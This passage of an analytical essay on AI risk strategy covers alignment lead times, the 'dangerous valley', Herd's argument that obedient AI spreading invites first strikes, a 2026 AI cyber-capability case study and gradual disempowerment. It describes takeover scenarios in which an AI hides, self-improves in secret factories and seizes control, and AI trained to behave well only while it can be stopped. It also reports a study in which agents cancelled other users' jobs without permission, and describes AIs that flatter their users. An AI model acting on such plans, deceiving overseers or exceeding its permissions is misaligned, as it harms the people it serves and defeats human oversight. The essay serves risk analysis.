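The comparison with the proposed law is more favourable to Amodei. With a tenfold speed-up, 84 days of alignment research would equal about 2.3 years of work, less than half of the work in the example. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would equal ten to fifteen years. This assumes that alignment researchers can use each new model from the first day and that competitors wait too. If Anthropic waited alone, it could use up a one-month lead long before the sixth generation, though it would lose less time if people and older models kept working on capabilities during each wait.

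Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do. Alexander calls this position SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and objects that it includes no plan for what to do if the race continues. Their disagreement depends largely on how much safer the leader is than whoever would replace it, and how much its stopping would help bring about a general pause.

For example, suppose the leader has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the company that would replace it has a 30 percent chance, and a general pause would reduce the risk to 5 percent. If no pause would happen otherwise, the leader should stop only if stopping has at least a 40 percent chance of leading to a pause. If the replacement's risk is 22 percent, a 12 percent chance is enough. Most companies probably think they are far more careful than their competitors, so they will find it easy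 to justify continuing.

### The dangerous valley

A leader that runs out of time may have AI that is only partly aligned, which could be worse than having made no progress. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the dangerous valley problem. As a system becomes safer, its developer may want to deploy it while the risk to everyone else still outweighs the benefit, because the developer receives much of the profit but would bear only a small part of the harm.

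Suppose a company would earn $20 billion by deploying a system but lose all $100 billion of its assets in a catastrophe. Society as a whole would gain $100 billion from the system but lose $10 trillion in a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected gain from deploying | Society's expected gain if the company deploys | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$10 billion | −$2.9 trillion | The company holds the system back, and nobody suffers |
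| 10% | +$10 billion | −$900 billion | The company deploys, and society is worse off |
| 0.5% | +$19.5 billion | +$50 billion | The company deploys, and society is better off |

In this example, the valley runs from a 1 percent to a 20 percent risk. Alignment research that reduces the risk from 30 percent to 10 percent does harm unless somebody continues the work or prevents deployment. Making the company pay for more of the damage would narrow the valley, but no company can pay more than it owns, and nobody can collect damages after human extinction.

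Competition may lead a company to deploy a system at a risk it would otherwise have rejected, because if a rival is a month behind, holding the system back also means losing the market. Karnofsky noted that making AI safe enough to sell could take much less effort than making it robustly safe. A company can train away the bad behaviour that customers see, and they would be satisfied, but the same training might teach the AI to behave well only while people are able to stop it.

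The W in the condition should therefore be the work needed to cross the whole valley. A leader that measures its progress by how well its models behave in ordinary use could stop halfway, believing it had finished.

### Which problems can wait for aligned superintelligence

If the leader does align its AI in time, it will have a superintelligent adviser that is trying to help. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people can leave some problems for that adviser to solve, but should work on others now, alongside alignment.

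They expect that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Human institutions wouldn't speed up as much. At ten times the historical pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, and President Kennedy would still have needed to sleep for some of them.

A problem can wait if it arises only after aligned superintelligence is available and doesn't need preparation beforehand. For example, diplomats have little reason to draft a treaty now about a weapon that nobody can build until years after superintelligence arrives. A superintelligence would understand the weapon better and could draft the treaty faster.

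Other problems arrive before an aligned superintelligence exists to help with them. AI that is far from superintelligent might help somebody engineer a pandemic or seize control of a government. If a coup succeeds six months before the aligned superintelligence is ready, it also determines who will give the superintelligence instructions.

People could in principle leave some other problems until later, but these become harder to solve once powerful groups have an interest in the outcome. The legal status of digital minds may be one. It would be fairly easy to give conscious AIs some protection before any exist. Once the world's largest companies depend on owning billions of them, an AI adviser could explain clearly why the law should change and still fail to get it changed.

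Governments could get some of this help sooner if they start using trustworthy AI before it is superintelligent. An official who has a week to respond to a new pathogen would benefit more from a very good AI adviser now than from a perfect one next year.

The most urgent of the early problems is the rival's own AI. Protecting other people from it takes time even with superintelligent help, because hospitals have to install the security fixes and factories have to produce the vaccines. If this takes a time D, the leader needs

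W/s + D ≤ L + P

If there is no agreed pause and the leader spends two months of a three-month lead on alignment, it has one month left for everything Karnofsky wanted Magma to do with its safe AI. Giving the AI to more people could speed up the defensive work, but it would also end the leader's control over how people use it.

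## What happens if aligned superintelligence then spreads

Suppose a developer aligns its superintelligence in time, and a year later dozens of governments and companies have equally capable AI that obeys them. Even though no AI has gone rogue, each owner can now ask for a plan to defeat all the others and expect a very good one. The world's safety then depends on what the most aggressive owner could do without being stopped or punished.

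### Herd's argument

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), the AI safety researcher Seth Herd argues that such a world would probably end in disaster. The argument has four premises:

1. The first aligned AIs will follow their owners' orders.
2. Nobody will use one to carry out a pivotal act.
3. AI capable of recursive self-improvement will therefore spread to more and more owners.
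4. Whoever attacks first will probably win, so eventually somebody will attack.

Herd expects obedient AI because the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. Obedience also seems easier to train than good values, and the makers of an obedient AI can correct their mistakes. He hopes he is wrong and that value alignment is just as easy. But value alignment might not last once the AI spreads. Someone who downloads the weights of an AI that refuses to help tyrants could retrain it to obey, much as people can already remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

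A pivotal act has to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. In the most dramatic version, the AI invents microscopic robots that melt the chips in every rival's data centre. Herd doesn't think the first holder's AI will be able to do that if AI improves fairly gradually. It would instead have to hack other projects to sabotage them, then watch the whole world for new ones. A weak attempt could fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge may not dare to try. Governments would be more willing, but their attempts would be more likely to escalate.

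If nobody acts, the number of owners grows until one of them tells an AI to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd imagines the AI building robot factories underground, or far from Earth if necessary, and using them to become more intelligent and develop weapons until it has one that will work. Better network security wouldn't stop this, because most of the work would happen off the network.

Herd compares the owners' situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody attacked. In a repeated game, players can punish an attacker in the next round, but a successful takeover may leave no next round.

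The number of owners matters a great deal. If each of n owners has a probability q of attacking in any year, and they decide independently, the chance of t peaceful years is

(1 − q)^(nt)

If q is 1 percent, the chance of a peaceful decade is about 61 percent with five owners and about 1 in 23,000 with a hundred.

### Whether a first strike would pay

Readers who replied to Herd pointed out a conflict between two of his premises, that a first strike is likely to succeed and that a pivotal act, which would stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, is too difficult. An attacker hasn't won if somebody else can build a new AI the following year and attack in turn, so a successful first strike has to include a pivotal act.

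Herd answers that a pivotal act could succeed and still be bloody and dangerous, so decent people would put it off and the worst owner might go first. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the argument, because the danger now comes mainly from owners who are willing to kill many people rather than from a game that pushes everyone to attack. In an addition to the post, Herd also drops the premise that nobody will carry out a pivotal act. He now says the first groups to control such AI will probably attempt one before it spreads, even if it is risky.

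Whether the owners are really in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much they want to win. Let peace be worth 1 to an owner and defeat 0. Let v be the value of winning a war the owner starts, w the chance that a first strike succeeds, and r the chance that a rival will strike if the owner waits. An owner whose strike fails gets 0, and one who survives a rival's failed strike still gets 1. Striking is worth wv and waiting is worth 1 − rw, so it pays to strike if

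w > 1/(v + r)

The table shows how likely a first strike must be to succeed before it pays.

| Chance that a rival will strike (r) | Owner who prefers peace to victory (v = 0.9) | Owner who values victory at twice peace (v = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never pays | 50% |
| 20% | 91% | 45% |
| 50% | 71% | 40% |

An owner who would rather live in peace than rule a damaged planet has no reason to attack unless somebody else might attack. If all the owners are like this and trust one another, peace is stable. But fear can make peaceful owners attack, and an ambitious owner will attack with only an even chance of winning. As AI spreads, the chance that at least one owner is ambitious grows, which gives the others more reason to be afraid.

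Superhuman advisers could help with the fear. Each owner's AI could foresee a ruinous war and suggest a deal that left everyone better off, and a well-designed adviser would do so without being asked. This would prevent wars that start from miscalculation, but not wars that an owner is right to expect to win, because an honest adviser would tell an ambitious owner if a plan had a 90 percent chance of success.

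A few owners might also deter one another, since an attacker would risk retaliation. Some of Herd's readers thought that more owners would strengthen deterrence, because everyone else would have a reason to unite against an aggressor. But to retaliate, the others must notice the attack in time or survive it, and an AI that prepares in hidden factories is trying to prevent both.

Herd accepts that nuclear weapons are a fairly similar case and that people have survived them so far, but he points out that only nine states have them. His later conclusion is that a handful of superintelligences under a few governments might coexist for a time, "but not indefinitely", unless the AIs think of ways to cooperate that no human has. He hopes that the first holders will instead declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits broadly. They would then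 use their obedient AI to solve value alignment and put an AI with good values in charge before somebody vicious gained power. (In 2026 he went further and defended concentrated control.)

### Offence and defence

Another objection to Herd is that few technologies favour attackers as strongly as his argument requires. Biotechnology may come closest. But an attacker can choose the weapon, so the average balance across technologies matters less than the balance where defence is weakest. Herd cites a similar argument by Eli Tyre, who thinks a pre-emptive pivotal act is necessary if the weapons that decide AI conflicts favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if somebody can develop and use them cheaply or quietly.

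Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes how a single technology could destroy civilisation. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of grey, for mixed or moderately harmful ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they can't uninvent a technology.

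Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, the police can't reliably stop every small group from doing something terrible, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

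His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 such people. Persuading half of them to change their minds would help little, because nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would need one attacker or a hundred thousand to devastate civilisation. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one and a million, halving the number of attackers lowers the chance of devastation by only about 5 percentage points.

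Bostrom's second kind of vulnerability is closer to Herd's scenario. It needs only a few powerful states and a weapon that rewards whoever uses it first. In the Cold War, both superpowers had missiles on submarines by the mid-1960s, and an attacker couldn't hope to find them all. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, either side could have expected to survive a war by starting it. In the model above, the submarines kept w low, and a superintelligence that could locate them would raise it again.

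The offence-defence balance of a technology can change over time. Bostrom describes a period of vulnerability that opens when someone discovers an easy way to cause destruction and closes when protection becomes affordable. He therefore wants people to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or at least soon afterwards. The order of invention matters even if people will eventually invent everything they can.

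This doesn't help if attack keeps its advantage however far technology advances. In that case, Bostrom sees no general solution except much stronger policing and global governance. His example of such policing is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear around the neck while AI monitors for suspicious behaviour. He says almost nothing about the dangers of such a system and leaves them for others to weigh.

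Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to protect people without relying on a powerful central authority. He calls his approach "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that easy defence and political freedom support each other. People who can easily protect themselves don't need a powerful protector, but if they can't, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. He also distrusts any plan that relies on good people being in charge, because the central authority is often the source of the danger. One of his examples is research, funded by several governments, that made viruses more dangerous and may have caused the Covid pandemic.

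Buterin imagines an epidemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, cheap testers detect the new virus within days, and laboratories anywhere can make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60 percent of people follow simple advice to wear masks or stay home, and the outbreak fades within two months. These measures don't have to be perfect to end an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If clean air halves that to 1.5, and 60 percent of infected people avoid passing the virus on, the average falls to 0.6 and the epidemic shrinks.

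Buterin, the best-known advocate of speeding up defence, finds one objection most compelling, which is that superintelligence may arrive before defences are ready. Replacing the ventilation in the world's buildings takes decades, and some of his critics expected superintelligence within about six years. In response, he would first make people liable for harm that AI causes. This might include the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to slow AI down by cutting the world's industrial computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two while people prepared.

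### The lag as time to prepare

Defenders can also use the time before a dangerous capability spreads, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The leading models show what bad actors will soon be able to do, and society has until the capability becomes widely available to protect itself. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) urged more work on adaptation alongside limits on what AI can do.

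Toner, an AI policy researcher, points out that any given AI capability gets cheaper over time. A government can restrict only the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous data centres, but it would eventually have to watch gaming computers to keep the ability to hack a power grid away from terrorists forever. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary garden soil. She thinks permanent restriction is ineffective and a threat to freedom, but she supports delays that give defenders more time.

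If defences take D months from the first warning and the lag is L months, the period of exposure is

E = D − L

or zero if the defences are ready first. With defences that take nine months and a lag of six, people are exposed for three months. Delaying the open release by a month reduces this to two. If researchers also predict the capability two months before it appears, and defenders start work then, the gap closes.

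New capabilities may arrive before defenders have dealt with the old ones. If a new threat appears every four months and each leaves people unprotected for three months, they are exposed three-quarters of the time. It is worse if the same engineers have to handle every threat in turn, because they get nine months of new work every four months and fall another five months behind each time. Toner is pessimistic about our chances if several threats arrive within a few years along with economic and political turmoil.

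Many of the preparations she lists don't involve AI. Governments could help power companies improve their security, plan for recovery from a large cyberattack, stockpile protective equipment, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. She says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these as sketches. Using the best AI to defend against weaker AI would help too, but somebody has to install and operate whatever the AI produces.

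### Cybersecurity in 2026

Cybersecurity is a good test of the idea because in 2026 a dangerous capability appeared in one company's model and reached the public within months. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

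Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to companies and organisations that maintain important software, such as Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation. The restriction was meant to give the software industry time to prepare. The software developer Willison (2026) agreed with it in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

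Anthropic then widened access in stages. About 50 partners had the model at first. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws and Anthropic was expanding the project, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme to create three tiers of access, according to *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026).

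The buffer lasted about half a year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out in November, about five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview, defenders had at most seven months between Anthropic's April announcement and the release of an equally capable model that anyone could download. In October, Barry measured a similar lag for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

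### How defenders used the time

Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its AI has found in open-source software shows a large gap between finding flaws and fixing them. These figures for 2 November come from the ledger and Anthropic's accompanying dashboard.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
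| Maintainers have published a fix | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, used the last of these figures and called the result a staggering failure. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck also noted that duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. The longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find it, and that person may be an attacker.

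*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checked this criticism against Anthropic's dashboard and found it partly unfair. The figure of 629 includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report. The ledger also leaves out fixes that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners make in their own products, which could be a large part of the benefit. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ended its review with an advertisement. But even by the more generous count, maintainers have fixed only about 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, and Anthropic has reported only about 13 percent of what it found.

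Human review is the bottleneck, as Anthropic itself says, and the company has confirmed some flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. In October it began sending unchecked reports to projects that asked for them, which moved the checking to the maintainers. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine left to assess. Cornelißen runs a much smaller project that checks each finding before reporting it and includes evidence. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings, but this approach is too slow for 38,000.

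Organisations can fix their own systems more easily. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) covers Anthropic's own systems, where it has paid staff and needs nobody's permission. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because an internal issue could be trivial. Still, much of the internet depends on volunteers who lack the staff and time. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before publishing the details. That could speed up fixes, but some maintainers will miss the deadline.

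Publishing a fix can also help attackers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed in Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026). An attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. D should therefore run until users have installed the fix, not just until a programmer has written it.

### How much harm attackers have done

Attackers have so far exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as evidence against the idea that Mythos-level AI is dangerous, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic was trying to get the flaws fixed before attackers learned of them. The list also wouldn't include flaws that an attacker found with similar AI and kept secret.

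The problem can also grow while the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays low. By early November, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 publicly catalogued flaws in all software for 2026. If attackers exploited 1 percent of them, they would be using about 935. If AI then doubled the number of flaws people find and the share stayed the same, attackers would be using about 1,870.

Officials described the threat in more serious terms as November went on. Early in the month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On 24 November, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open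 models or with closed models they accessed through illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities, but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The rise also began before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so that release can't have caused it. It seems to show that ordinary attackers can do a lot of harm with weaker AI when organisations neglect basic precautions. The buffer was of little use to those organisations because they hadn't dealt with problems that were already well known when it began. The illegal resellers are a separate problem, since they can give attackers access to a closed model long before an open one catches up.

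Some advocates of open models have had second thoughts. Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a run of serious disclosures that people had started calling "Black October". He took the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were helping to fix the problem. He expected the number of newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

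The next buffer has already begun. On 1 December the NCSC reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, which would give them the same ability between April and July 2027. The NCSC advises organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours, rather than the months many currently take.

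The restricted release gave defenders time, which the best-resourced seem to have used, though those with the fewest resources used much less of it. Nothing catastrophic has followed so far, but Kimi's weights have been public for only about a month.

### What carries over to biology

The same bottleneck is worse in biology. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and people would have to take them, whereas a software fix can be copied at almost no cost.

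Biological attacks could be disastrous even if few succeeded, whereas cyberattacks are mostly survivable and frequent enough for defenders to learn from them. In a scenario Bostrom calls "moderately easy bio-doom", a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to make a pathogen that could kill billions. He thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years in such a world, because only one team would have to succeed.

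Defenders have some advantages in biology. Criminals can make money from stolen data but have little to gain from an epidemic, so fewer people would want to start one. An attacker needs physical materials, and suppliers can check who is ordering them. Cleaning the air protects against viruses nobody has identified yet, while most software fixes close a single hole. But these defences take a long time to build, so they would have to be in place well before the capability spreads.

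Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for one biological threat had already begun. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices make known pathogens. If open-weight models are as close behind the leading models in biology as in hacking, that buffer has probably run out, and the remaining protection is the difficulty of the laboratory work and how well suppliers screen their customers.

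### What carries over to superintelligence

The buffer is less useful against the attack that Herd fears. In 2026, defenders could study a strong model before most attackers had one like it. Herd's attacker starts level with everyone else and then gets ahead in secret, so defenders have no public model to learn from and don't know when their defences must be ready. Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument for a related reason. People have long adapted to the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have no experience of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

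The NCSC's finding that attackers use familiar weaknesses may not apply to a superintelligence either. It concerns people with limited skill who want money and have plenty of easy targets. A superintelligence working for an ambitious government could look for a weakness nobody has thought of. Somebody trying to take over the world also doesn't need the victim to survive and pay, as a criminal demanding a ransom does.

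Aligned superintelligence could, however, remove the human bottleneck that slowed defenders in 2026. It could check all 38,000 findings, write the fixes, test them against every system that might break and install them overnight. If owners let it do this, D might fall from months to days, and a short lag would be enough. But maintainers now review changes because a bad one can cause as much damage as an attack. To get fixes this quickly, they would have to let AI change hospitals' and power companies' software faster than any person could follow, and owners who insisted on checking each change would be the easiest to attack.

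## How widely shared, obedient AI could still push people aside

Competition can push owners to stop checking their AI's work even when nobody is attacking them. A bank that has an employee approve every loan will lose customers to a bank whose AI approves loans in seconds. Even if AI is widely available, every system obeys its owner and nobody tries to seize power, people could still give up most of their influence through millions of decisions to let AI act unchecked, each reasonable for whoever made it.

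### Why institutions might stop serving people

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues set out in detail how this gradual disempowerment could happen. The machine-learning conference ICML published a version of their argument that year, under the title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument starts with why institutions serve people at all. Governments need people to earn taxable wages, staff offices and fight wars, and companies need them as workers. People can therefore bargain by striking, resigning or refusing orders, even with leaders who don't care about them.

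Once AI does the same work better and for less money, people's bargaining power shrinks, and competition can push them out of their jobs even if nobody wants that. An employer who keeps human staff has higher costs than one who doesn't, and eventually has to copy the competitor or close. The same happens with managers, because a company that waits for a person to decide is slower than one that doesn't.

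Economic losses then weaken people politically. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has little financial reason to keep citizens happy, and with AI police and soldiers, it wouldn't need citizens' cooperation to stay in power. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

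Culture could also drift by itself as AI produces more of what people read, watch and talk to. In the past, harmful ideas had a natural limit. If a movement persuaded its members to stop farming, they would starve unless they changed their minds. If machines do the farming, the movement can keep growing. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, criticises much of the theory but considers this one of its best points.

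Each of these losses makes the others worse. People without wages have less money to spend on politics, a state that doesn't need them has less reason to protect their income, and people whose culture portrays human decisions as slow and careless will support handing more of them to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI with its designer's intentions wouldn't be enough to stop this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would. They think the loss would be global and permanent, and that it could even end in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources that the economy could use elsewhere.

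Individuals' reliance on AI could help push people aside. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, doesn't treat following an AI's advice as a problem in itself. A patient who follows good medical advice usually gains control over their life. The problem is when using AI leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that aren't really their own. If people who use AI in that way still outcompete people who work without it, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody holds.

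### Why aligned AI might protect people's share

Kulveit and colleagues assume that people who lose their jobs also lose their influence. But people could still have influence through what they own, and an aligned AI could look after their property for them.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a general reason to think that this could work. The name comes from a game theory proof about board games in which an extra piece never hurts. The second player can't have a strategy that always wins such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Christiano's assumption is that people with aligned AI can similarly copy whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain long-term influence. If so, people who start with 99 percent of the world's resources should end up with about 99 percent of the influence over its future.

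The same reasoning applies to competition among obedient AIs. Suppose the most profitable strategy is to buy robot factories and let AI run them without human managers. A retired teacher with some savings can tell her own AI to invest in those factories. Her savings then grow as fast as anyone else's, even if she doesn't work in the factories or understand them.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its owner's wishes will also respect the owner's mistakes, so it will do worse than an AI that pursues its own goals. Christiano replied that the owner wouldn't give orders as specific as "start a car company". The owner would ask the AI to make money and keep the owner in control of it, and could decide later what to do with the money. This answers the objection if people do give such broad instructions. Christiano also worried that some people would hand their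 resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

### Where the protection could fail

The argument requires people's resources to grow as fast as everyone else's. Let R be the resources of people who insist on keeping a say in how their AI acts, divided by the resources of organisations that have stopped consulting anybody. If the second group grows faster by g a year, then after t years

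R(t) = R(0) × e^(−gt)

The people's share falls to half when R reaches 1, which takes ln R(0) / g years.

| How much faster the others grow (g) | Years until a 90% share falls to half | Years until a 99% share falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point a year | 220 | 460 |
| 10 percentage points a year | 22 | 46 |
| 50 percentage points a year | 4.4 | 9.2 |

A gap of one percentage point would hardly matter for generations in today's economy. But if the economy doubled every year, a gap of 50 points would be quite possible, and people could lose their majority within a decade.

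Speed is the most obvious source of such a gap. If an AI can negotiate a contract in a minute but its owner takes a day to approve it, the owner will miss most of the good contracts. Davidson points out that owners can avoid this by not overseeing their AIs and just collecting the profits. That would protect their wealth, but perhaps not their influence. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of the King, who has very little say in how the government spends it. An owner who never overrules the AI could end up in a similar position.

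People's values can also slow the growth of their wealth. People want food, housing and time with their families, while an organisation can put all its profits into growth. Fixed costs matter less as people get richer. Someone who spends $50,000 a year from a fortune of $1 million gives up five percentage points of growth, but with $100 million the same spending takes away only 0.05 points. Costs that grow with the economy are a bigger problem. If people insist on clean rivers, every new factory they build has to meet that standard, while a competitor with lower standards can build factories that don't.

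People might also be unable to defend what they own. Shares are worth something only if a state enforces the owner's rights. Today someone who loses their savings can usually live on their wages and start again, but a person who lives entirely on investments can't. People would therefore depend more on the state for their survival at a time when the state needed them less. People's bodies are hard to defend too, since a company can keep a backup of its AI on another continent but nobody can back up a person.

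Even if none of this happens, the strategy only preserves the share that people start with. Billions of people own little besides their ability to work, which AI would make much less valuable. Copying a billionaire's investment strategy wouldn't help those who have nothing to invest.

### Whether everyone would lose influence or only most people

Davidson thinks that without misaligned AI, gradual disempowerment would mostly move power from many people to a few. If AIs don't earn wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50 percent and give people the money. AI may produce most culture, but people with money will still choose what to buy, and they can copy those who are visibly doing well.

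He finds it especially hard to see how the people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose control. There are only a few dozen of them, and if alignment works, each can ask a truthful superintelligence whether current policies will end badly. He guesses that every human losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks that people, with help from powerful AI, could respond to a gradual problem once they understood it better.

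Defenders of the theory reply that people can't always escape a problem they see coming. A chief executive who expects the company's AI to take over in a hundred years might accept that in return for a century of wealth, and rivals who refused such a deal would fall behind. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the benefits. These obstacles are real, but agreement among a few dozen people with superhuman advisers seems much easier than agreement among millions of businesses.

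The two sides also disagree about what happened to kings. One side cites monarchs as evidence that rulers can keep the crown and the palace while their power becomes ceremonial. The other side points out that Charles I of England was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later British kings gave up power with those examples in mind. If AI displaced human rulers in the same way, it would look more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual drift.

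Davidson also builds the strongest version of the theory he can. In this scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for different customers. People increasingly accept that their AIs sometimes pursue goals of their own, and they buy AIs that flatter them and play down the long-term risks. People who want truthful AI are also more reluctant to deploy it, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. But the AIs are slightly misaligned, so the scenario doesn't show perfectly obedient AI pushing people aside.

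Davidson's argument about the elite seems right, but it would be little comfort to everyone else. A retired teacher who has lost her income and influence is no better off because a few dozen people kept theirs. Those few might end up ruling her without having planned a coup, because they owned the right companies when wages disappeared.

### When every user has an obedient agent

So far this is all theory, but researchers can test one part of it by giving well-behaved AI agents to several people and seeing whether the group does well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) did this in 77 scenarios where users compete for something they share. It compared a single agent that serves all the users (a coordinator) with a team in which each agent serves one user and can message the other agents. The tests used five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, though not every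 test included all five.

In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers try to get their fixes into a shared project before a deadline. In the third, patients need urgent appointments at a clinic that is already full, so booking one patient means moving another. The table gives the average results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible result.

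| Environment | Model | One agent for everybody | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Shared software project | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, groups order food or book trips, and one user has a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator fulfilled the request about twice as often as the teams did.

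The teams failed in different ways. In the computing test, many agents in large groups never did anything. In groups of four, 66 percent of Sonnet 5 agents acted at some point, but only 10 percent did in groups of sixteen. Some agents from other developers cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. The group usually did better in runs where this happened. In the group bookings, agents often paid before reading their messages. Somebody had sent the paying agent a message about the special request in at least 94 percent of completed bookings, but the agent had read it before paying in only 47 to 67 percent.

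These results show a gap in the strategy-stealing argument, which is about the share of influence people keep. If everyone's agent competes equally well, each user may keep a fair share of the computing budget while the group wastes much of it on unfinished jobs. Similarly, people could keep 99 percent of the influence over the world even as the world becomes much worse.

Most of the failures had fairly simple remedies. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call, Opus 5 teams succeeded 95.3 percent of the time, more often than the coordinator. In the computing test, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator once they had a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first, but teams of sixteen did not. For group bookings, the best remedies made agents read their messages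 before paying. Separate agents can work well together, but each kind of problem needed its own rule.

### When every agent does only its own job

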